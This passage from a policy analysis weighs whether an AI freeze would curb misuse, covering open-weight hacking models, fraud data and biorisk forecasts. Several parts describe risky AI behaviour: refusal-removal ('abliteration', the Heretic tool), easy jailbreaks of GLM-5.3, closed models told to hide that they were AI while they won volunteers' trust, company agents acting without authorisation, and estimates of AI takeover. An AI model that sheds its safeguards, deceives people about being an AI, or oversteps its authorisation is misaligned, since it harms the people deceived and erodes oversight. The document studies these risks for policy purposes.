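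*The Hackening Has Begun* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that 5.2% of all the critical flaws ever reported had come out in October, with a week of the month still to go. It also reports that roughly half of all critical flaws ever found date from 2026. If so, an average month of 2026 accounted for about 5% of the total, and October was on course for nearly 7%. October was therefore a busy month in an extraordinary year, and it probably became famous because the flaws were in software that so many people depend on.

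AI seems to be a large part of the reason for the rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared statistics on the disclosure and exploitation of flaws and concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both. It was published on the last day of September, so it describes the trend leading up to October. The count of flaws can't show who found them or with which model, and it also rises when companies assign more people to look for them.

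Nobody seems to have publicly tied the wave of disclosures to open-weight models in particular. The nearest link is the website campaign, which ran into October and used DeepSeek for part of its work. The name "Black October" also covers several unrelated things, as Lake includes human errors and unauthorised actions by AI companies' own agents, neither of which is misuse by criminals.

A disclosed flaw is also different from an attack. Grams IT's *Black October 2026* (2026), a German blog post, calls the month a record one for flaws but an ordinary one for attacks in its headline. That may understate the attacks, given those on PHP and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November. But many disclosures are good news, because someone found a flaw and told the people who could fix it. At the end of October, Lambert still largely held the view, first argued a few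 weeks earlier, that there was little public evidence of harm from GLM-5.3, but was "nervous about it".

Lambert expects the rise in disclosures to level off, but only after a long time. A freeze might bring that point forward. Models that no longer improve can find only certain kinds of flaw, so once people had used them to search the most important software thoroughly, there would be fewer flaws left for them to find, except in newly written code. Until then, a freeze would not slow the discoveries, and attackers could still exploit the patch gap.

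### Modified models on Hugging Face

Someone who wants an open-weight model that doesn't refuse can download one with the refusals already removed. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). "Abliterated" refers to a technique based on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer. A free tool called Heretic also removes refusals.

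Some of the people who upload these models advertise them for crime, or come close to it. One described a version of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Another, Audnai, offered a GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, as well as an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are the uploaders' claims about their own models, but they are plausible because Fasano and colleagues found it easy to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

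Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down an Audnai version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber", but it left up other modified models by the same person. The company did not reply when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that one and not the others. The rules give the company some discretion, because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for hacking.

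*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the story, reports that Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, attributes most of the demand for such models to legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, but sees an obvious risk in giving them to everyone. The technology ethicist Catherine Flick thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

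The figure of 6,500 counts the models available, and nobody knows how many downloads lead to an attack. Many of the models are probably small or nearly identical. Removing them all would mainly affect people without the skill or patience to make their own, which would still be useful because these people gain the most from AI. A freeze with a publication ban could require Hugging Face to remove the models.

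### Why the published cases are a biased sample

The model an attacker used can appear in an incident report only if someone identifies it. The victim usually can't, because a stolen password or an intruder's command looks much the same regardless of who or what produced it.

In May 2026, Google announced that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit, meaning working attack code for a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The code would have let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google described it as the first such exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the evidence in the code included unusually tidy formatting and a severity score that the AI had made up. Google did not believe its own Gemini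 model had been involved, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, so the attacker could have used any other capable model, open or closed.

The company that runs a closed model can read an attacker's requests, connect them to an account and publish what it finds, as Anthropic did with the Chinese espionage campaign. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer this way. A long list of Claude cases may therefore partly reflect how carefully Anthropic looks for misuse.

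Suppose, as a made-up example, that investigators know of 20 attacks using closed models and two using private copies of open-weight models. If they discover half the attacks of each kind, the true totals are 40 and four. If they discover half the closed-model attacks but only one in 20 of the others, the true totals are 40 and 40. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so the published cases are consistent with either pattern.

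Open-weight models that people use through an online service fall somewhere in between. DeepSeek could presumably have read the Zhuhai attacker's requests, as OpenAI did, but the public learns of misuse this way only if the provider looks for it and is willing to publish what it finds. Companies that host other developers' open-weight models may have even less reason to do either. Companies that do publish have their own interests. Palo Alto Networks, for example, follows its account of the DeepSeek campaign with a list of its products that would help.

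Some cases became public only because the attackers were careless. These may be a slightly fairer sample, because exposed files can reveal the use of a privately run model as easily as the use of a closed model. The settings and logs are on the attacker's machine in either case. The Zhuhai attacker's AI agent exposed its own files by starting a file server in the wrong folder. The ransomware partners left a directory open to the internet, and the inexperienced hacker left logs behind. CyberInsider reports the same mistake by a Chinese-speaking group, which used AI-assisted tools against web servers and had a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack.

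In the first three of these cases, the files showed that the attackers had used commercial services or DeepSeek's own online service. This is weak evidence that private copies were still uncommon among hackers in 2026. There are only three cases, and hackers who run their own models may also be more careful about the files they leave behind.

Most criminals will probably choose online services over open-weight models for as long as the services tolerate them, because the services are more convenient. The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, while an online service charges a few dollars and works immediately. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, whom Forlini interviewed, notes that open models can be harder to set up, although they cost less to use.

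Governments could require every company that runs a capable model for customers, including an open-weight one, to verify its customers' identities, watch for attacks and close attackers' accounts. None of the drafts for a freeze depends on such a rule, and the rule would work without a freeze. It would have stopped or slowed some of the attackers in these reports, at least if China had adopted it too. But the more capable attackers would then have a reason to run their own copies of open-weight models, and fewer of their attacks would appear in incident reports.

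## Fraud: loss figures, police cases and experiments

Fraud may be the misuse a freeze would affect least. Fraudsters mainly need fluent text, a convincing voice and sometimes a fake face, and models already on sale or free to download can produce all three. The main uncertainty is whether stronger AI agents would let criminals automate whole operations, which still need many people.

### Losses with and without AI

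Victims reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up about 85% of those losses. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
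| Fake or hijacked business emails | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

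The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI played a part, so $893 million is probably too low as a measure of fraud involving AI. It may still be too high as a measure of marginal risk, since some of these victims would have lost their money even if the scammer hadn't had AI. The figure may also include scams that merely advertise a fake AI trading tool.

The trend in reported losses does not suggest that AI has transformed fraud so far. Losses more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and then took three years to double again. This is weak evidence, because large totals usually grow more slowly in percentage terms and nobody knows what losses would have been without AI.

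Many victims never complain to the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates from a survey that 15 million Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than three times the FBI's total. More than half of the scams cost $500 or less, but the average was $5,578, so the estimate depends heavily on a few very large losses, which surveys measure poorly.

In Britain, losses from unauthorised payments, including card fraud, fell by 5% in 2025, to £703.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Losses from transfers that criminals tricked customers into making rose by 19%, to £576.4 million. The consumer group Which? partly blames AI for the rise but doesn't estimate how much AI contributed.

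### Three cases

In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid about $25 million after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of the company's chief financial officer. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, mention the theft alongside romance fraud and cryptocurrency scams that used cloned voices. Investigators have not publicly named the software, but it existed almost three years ago, so a freeze could not stop someone from trying the same thing again.

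More is known about the tools behind a fake phone message from January 2024, which was meant to influence an election rather than steal money. Tens of thousands of Democratic voters heard what sounded like President Biden telling them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the recording for $150. He used ElevenLabs, a closed commercial service that offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

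Criminals also steal large sums without any reported use of AI. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people. Their network had cheated more than 600 Americans by posing as technical support staff or US officials. The FBI links the network to more than $48.7 million in losses, almost twice what Arup lost, and does not mention AI in its account of the case.

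### Phishing

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, people clicked on 12% of ordinary scam emails taken from online databases, 54% of those written by human experts, 54% of those AI produced without help, and 56% of those AI produced with some human help. A year earlier, AI had needed human help to match the experts.

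Comparing AI-written emails with the low rate for ordinary scam emails exaggerates what AI adds, because the ordinary emails were not personalised. The comparison with experts is fairer, and it suggests that AI mainly makes expert work cheap. By 2024 a criminal could send personalised emails to everyone on a long list without hiring anyone to write them.

Heiding and Lermen (2025) later tested older people in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California and sent each one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Meta's models wrote 91 of the emails and got eight clicks, while DeepSeek's wrote 40 and got none. Both companies had published the weights of their leading models at the time. The emails differed in content, so the results don't rank the models fairly,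 but they show that someone with an open-weight model could fool some people.

The trial included no emails written by people, so it can't show how much AI added. The volunteers had agreed to a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. But clicking a link is only the start of a fraud, and most people who click would probably not lose money.

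### Romance scams

In a romance scam, the criminal spends weeks or months winning someone's trust, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Many of these scams come from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to do the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them, largely from scripts. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

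From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. The gangs also used face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that a scammer's false identity was real. Bosses told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Running a downloaded copy of a Chinese model on the gang's own computers would avoid that risk, but ChatGPT evidently served the gangs well enough.

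The same researchers then tested whether AI could build trust by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, unaware that one was an AI agent. The agent ran on two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and its software added delays and small typing mistakes to make it seem human. Both models had been trained to disclose that they are AI, but an instruction not to reveal it was enough to overcome that training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more.

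The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. But the result probably understates what AI can do now. The best open-weight models have since overtaken both models used in the trial in general ability, so a freeze would leave criminals with something better than the trial's agent.

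### Cloned voices

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone 220 people's voices from two short recordings each. When listeners heard a real recording followed by a clone of the same person, they judged the two voices to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made this mistake with two different people whose voices were similar. A separate group, who knew that some of the clips were AI-generated, identified the clones correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

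*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also reports that ElevenLabs clones could sound as real as human voices. The researchers carefully chose and cleaned up their recordings, as a patient scammer might.

Neither study tested open-weight voice software, but Müller and Choong did. In their study, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements in an online listening game with voices from 138 systems. Players spotted 61% of the fakes made by commercial services and 66% of those made by the type of system that dominates open-source software. Downloadable software is therefore almost as convincing as commercial services. Voice models tend to be much smaller than leading language models, so developers could probably keep training and publishing better ones under a freeze like the one in the 2025 draft treaty.

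People did even worse with scam scripts in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 22 people listened to 16 short openings of scam calls and judged whether each voice was AI or human. They were right only 37.5% of the time. Half of the clips used stock AI voices from a commercial service. The other half were recordings of people reading the same scripts aloud, including written-in hesitations, which may explain why listeners often mistook the human voices for AI.

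All of these tests probably overstate how well people would detect a fake voice in a real scam. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites research showing that people's judgements depend partly on whether they know they might hear a fake, and someone who thinks their daughter is calling from a police station has had no such warning.

Software detects fake voices better than people do. In Müller and Choong's game, a detector was right 94.5% of the time. But if one call in 1,000 used a fake voice, and the detector made mistakes equally often on real and fake voices, it would raise nearly 60 false alarms for every fake it caught. Such detectors also tend to do worse on voice systems they were not trained on.

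### What better agents could change

A supporter of a freeze could argue that these experiments cover only parts of a fraud, and that the real danger is an agent that runs the whole operation. Such an agent could work in any language, hold thousands of conversations at once and operate without a compound that police could raid. Gressel and colleagues think the gangs will eventually automate the whole process, although by 2025 no insider had reported a gang doing so. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a system researchers built to make scam phone calls by itself, which often got people to reveal sensitive information in controlled experiments.

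Insiders interviewed by Gressel's team mainly cited cost as the reason gangs were not automating more, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. A freeze would not keep model prices high. In AISI's hacking tests, 100 million tokens on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, and a scam conversation lasting several weeks would probably need fewer tokens than that. Workers currently drop anyone who seems poor or replies too slowly, but at such prices an automated scam could profit from victims who lose only a few hundred dollars.

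The final stage might be harder to automate. Insiders said that taking the money required improvisation and close attention to a victim's doubts, and that it was too important to leave to a machine. In the division of 300 people, AI could replace the 261 who chatted with victims, but the other 39 would still have to do everything else, and they could not handle ten times as many victims. A more reliable agent might remove this limit, and a freeze might prevent anyone from building one. But the gangs seem cautious because they fear wasting weeks of work, and the insiders' accounts don't show that current models would fail.

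Fraud would therefore probably keep growing under a freeze, though perhaps more slowly than without one. Even a large increase would be a different kind of harm from a pandemic. Gallup's $68 billion is about 0.2% of annual US economic output. Ten times as much would be a national crisis, but it would not kill millions of people, and most of the money would be transferred rather than destroyed. Fraud can still devastate individual victims. In 2025 one FBI programme referred 38 victims of investment scams for suicide intervention.

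Fraud could also make people distrust genuine messages, which is the kind of gradual damage that worries Vredenburgh. Müller and Choong found some sign of this. Players recognised 64% of real recordings as real, down from 73% in a similar game in 2021, while success at spotting fakes hardly changed. The two games used different recordings, which may account for some of the drop. Players who expect half the clips to be fake are also more suspicious than people answering the phone.

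### Controls that work with any model

An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial had nearly lost money in a real scam shortly before, but his bank declined the payment. This kind of control works whether the scammer used the latest closed model, an old open-weight one or no AI at all.

Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom criminals trick into making a transfer. Seers reports that no other country requires this. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money the rule covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The rate for 2024 was 61%.

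It is less clear whether the rule reduces fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review that found lower losses and a net benefit in the rule's first year. Yet losses from these transfers rose by 19% in 2025, and UK Finance, the trade body for the banks that pay the refunds, says in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud. Part of the explanation may be that criminals have moved to payments the rule excludes, such as international transfers and those within a single bank, where Which? says the increase was especially sharp.

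Banks seem to be better at stopping payments the customer never approved than payments the customer was tricked into making. They prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, which Payment Expert describes as 70p in every £1 attempted. That share is correct only if losses from tricked customers are left out, and it falls to 57p when they are included.

Acting quickly after a fraudulent payment can still save the money. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In one case, a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI already knew the account from an earlier complaint, so the banks were able to recall the money. Delaying large or unusual transfers would give banks and victims more time to stop fraudulent payments. But those 3,900 cases covered only about 6% of all reported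 losses, and many victims notice too late. When FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were being cheated in investment scams, 78% didn't know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million.

Checking a caller's or sender's identity is more reliable than judging how they sound. An employee can defeat a cloned voice, however good, by hanging up and ringing the finance director on a known number. Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic proof of a sender's identity because a fraudulent email can be word for word the same as a genuine one. These checks don't help when the victim has never met the real person, as in most romance scams.

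Police action against the people who run scams has had mixed results. The FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 2025, but reported losses to fake technical support still rose by 46% that year, and losses to people posing as officials almost doubled. American investigators have also set up a task force to pursue the leaders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites. Raids could free many trafficked workers, but they would also make forced labour riskier for the gangs, and Gressel and colleagues expect that risk to speed up the move to AI.

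## What experts predict: surveys, risk estimates and public forecasts

Trials and attack tests measure what models can do, but not how likely someone is to use one to kill a large number of people. Nobody is known to have done this, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Researchers have asked experts for estimates or made their own by guessing how many people would try and how often they would succeed. None of them asked what the risk would be under a freeze.

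### The 2025 survey on epidemics

The best-known figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028.

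The experts then considered 13 abilities that AI might gain. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. A few other abilities raised it about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. In another survey the institute ran after the o3 result, however, the median was still 0.3%. That survey had different respondents and a slightly broader definition, but the broader definition should, if anything, have raised the figure. Experts' forecasts of the risk if AI gains a capability may therefore be a poor guide to what experts will think once it does.

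In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Their median estimate for that world was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies and governments ensured that frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), and that suppliers of synthetic DNA in major economies screened customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

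The requirement for closed weights is the closest these surveys came to asking about a freeze. But the 0.4% estimate is for all the precautions together, so it doesn't show how much closed weights would achieve alone. The requirement also wouldn't affect models people had already downloaded, whereas screening would still help.

### Predicting the Active Site trial

In the institute's next survey, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict how many beginners in the Active Site trial would complete all three core laboratory tasks. They collected the forecasts before the trial's results were known.

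| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the ranking is uncertain. All three groups expected AI to help noticeably.

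Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. It is reasonable that such a surprising result changed the estimates only slightly, because the trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do.

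Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed after they saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something or only moved towards the group.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a later trial found that AI helped more. If 25% of beginners with AI succeeded, against 5% without, the median estimate for an outbreak rose to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%. But the forecasters predicted that only 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

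If the forecasters are right, a freeze would prevent little of this danger before 2030, because beginners would not be doing much better by then even without one. Their record gives some reason for doubt. Forecasters in the first survey expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a virology test, while those in the second expected it to help people in the laboratory more than it did. Since these errors ran in opposite directions, nobody knows whether the forecasts for 2030 are too high or too low.

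### Deaths from open-weight models

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated the effect of publishing the weights of models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic had just said that it could not rule out this ability in Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt compared a world in which developers publish such models with one in which the models stay closed and well guarded.

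Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He guesses that publishing the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 extra deaths a year on average. His total of about 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of a much worse pandemic. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain and that a few extreme outcomes account for much of it. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that publishing the weights would bring economic benefits that large.

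Greenblatt nevertheless thinks publication might be worth it, because he is more worried about AI taking over. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. He thinks open weights would reduce the danger of a takeover by letting outside researchers retrain models and study their inner workings, and by showing the public what AI can do. To save as many lives as it loses, a year of publication would have to lower that 20% by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

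Greenblatt does not campaign for publication, and he wants developers who publish to test their models for this danger and remove virology from the training data. But he thinks people who mainly fear a takeover should not campaign against publication either. He would probably change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without human help, or help design new biological weapons. The sponsors of the US bill think today's models can already automate AI research. If they are right, his argument may no longer apply to the best of today's models.

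One critic replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, so developers could get most of the benefit with less risk by publishing only the small models. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but expected researchers to use larger models as the tools for studying them improved. Another critic pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt accepted that few people would try, but thought one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have. A third critic thought 0.1 points was too low.

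A freeze would weaken Greenblatt's case for tolerating open weights. If it worked, it would reduce the danger of an AI takeover, so open weights could do less to reduce it further, while the expected deaths from pandemics would stay the same. Greenblatt himself says the trade would probably make no sense if society were going to handle the later risks well. But a freeze is meant to give safety researchers time, and open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to study. Companies could reduce that advantage by giving researchers more access to closed models.

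In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reaches a lower estimate by splitting the problem into more steps. The calculation covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. Righetti estimates how many people have the relevant education, how many of those could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die.

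In the scenario with AI, a trial has found that an extra 10% of science graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza, a panel of experts has judged AI's attack plans satisfactory, and nobody has taken further precautions.

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
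| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The model assumes that very few of these people would want to attack anyone. The rate is highest among biologists with doctorates, about three in ten million of whom would try in a given year. In the model, one attack in five causes an epidemic that kills around 2.5 million people. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates for the AI scenario were somewhat lower, at 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year.

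Greenblatt's 100,000 is seven times Righetti's central estimate but within the 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The estimates probably differ partly because Righetti leaves out states and considers AI that finds new dangerous viruses in a separate scenario, which raises the total to 50,000. Both estimates depend on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

### Predictions about the first attack

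Other researchers have studied how a major attack might happen rather than how likely it is. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two fictional scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

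Its attention to distributors helps in judging open weights, since a freeze that covered only training would leave sites such as Hugging Face to decide which models to offer. But predictions about what the first attack will look like can't be turned into a yearly risk.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, is more sceptical. It argues that many predicted threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Open-weight models increasingly fit that description for hacking, but they fit it much less well for biology, where most beginners in the Active Site trial failed.

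### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Some forecasts about hacking can already be checked against what happened. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it predicted that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that "It would be chaos." On 10 April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster".

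Lambert, who writes about open models and later collected these quotations, thought such warnings were exaggerated. But Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April, treated hacking as a more tangible danger than the biological risks people had earlier feared from open models. It also noted that outsiders did not yet know exactly what Mythos could do.

By June some governments seemed to think they could not stop the abilities from spreading. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from people who would misuse them.

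On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, warned that open-weight models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that his warning came only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

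Anthropic's prediction that Mythos-class hacking abilities would spread came true within five months. At the end of September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that the company itself had found them in GLM-5.3.

Predictions about the harm are harder to check. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed. In Lambert's view, if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more break-ins but no "step change in risk". Lambert added that warnings of crippled infrastructure could be proved wrong, and probably would be.

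On 30 October, after the events of Black October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but regretted the word "fine", which understated the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. Lambert thought the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost, and that some of the people who had warned about this deserved more credit. But Lambert still thought a flaw was only one step towards harm. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for instance, a criminal would also need to get people to visit a particular webpage.

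Mowshowitz (2026), who had predicted chaos, partly agreed about the damage. In *AI #192*, written the day before Lambert's retreat, he noted that there had been no major damage because security testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins. But he thought this was "borrowed time".

So far the milder forecasts have been the most accurate. Brockman and Lambert were on opposite sides, but both predicted an acceleration, and the NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which is consistent with that. No disaster of the kind Wiblin described has followed GLM-5.3's release. However, that release doesn't show what would have happened in April, because defenders had spent the months in between using Mythos to look for flaws. They would not have had that time if Anthropic had lost the weights on the first day. Lambert may therefore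 be right about August but wrong about April, which would mean that the delay helped a lot.

People also disagree about how much evidence to wait for before acting. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals with open-weight models will do billions of dollars of damage. It argues that waiting for proof would be folly in the case of a takeover, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, whereas criminals' break-ins are a familiar problem that people can see and respond to. That argument is fair for fraud and most hacking, but weaker for biology, where the first clear evidence might be a pandemic.

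### Using the forecasts to judge a freeze

The surveys' estimates for 2028 presumably include risk from AI models that don't exist yet. A freeze today would remove that part of the risk, but nobody asked respondents how large it was. It could range from a small share of the estimate, for someone who thinks today's models are already dangerous, to nearly all of it, for someone who expects the danger to come from the next generation.

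The difference between the two conditional estimates, 0.3% and 1.5%, also doesn't measure how much risk a freeze would remove. An expert who learns that AI has matched a team of virologists may raise the risk estimate partly because the news suggests that AI is advancing quickly in general. A treaty that stopped AI from reaching that level would also change the world in other ways, for instance by getting rival governments to inspect one another's data centres.

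Righetti's two scenarios are easier to apply, because they depend on what AI enables people to do, whenever it was trained. The following figures assume a ten-year freeze with no change in defences or the number of would-be attackers. If open-weight models stay below Righetti's thresholds throughout, the baseline risk of 0.15% a year adds up to about a 1.5% chance of at least one such epidemic. If they are already above the thresholds, the risk is 1% a year, which adds up to nearly 10%. Better screening would lower both figures, but further fine-tuning could push models past the thresholds during the freeze.

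Forecasters could estimate directly how much misuse a freeze would prevent and how much it would leave. They would need to give the risk for a particular year under three conditions: AI keeps advancing, training stops but people keep the models they have, and training stops with no dangerous models in circulation.
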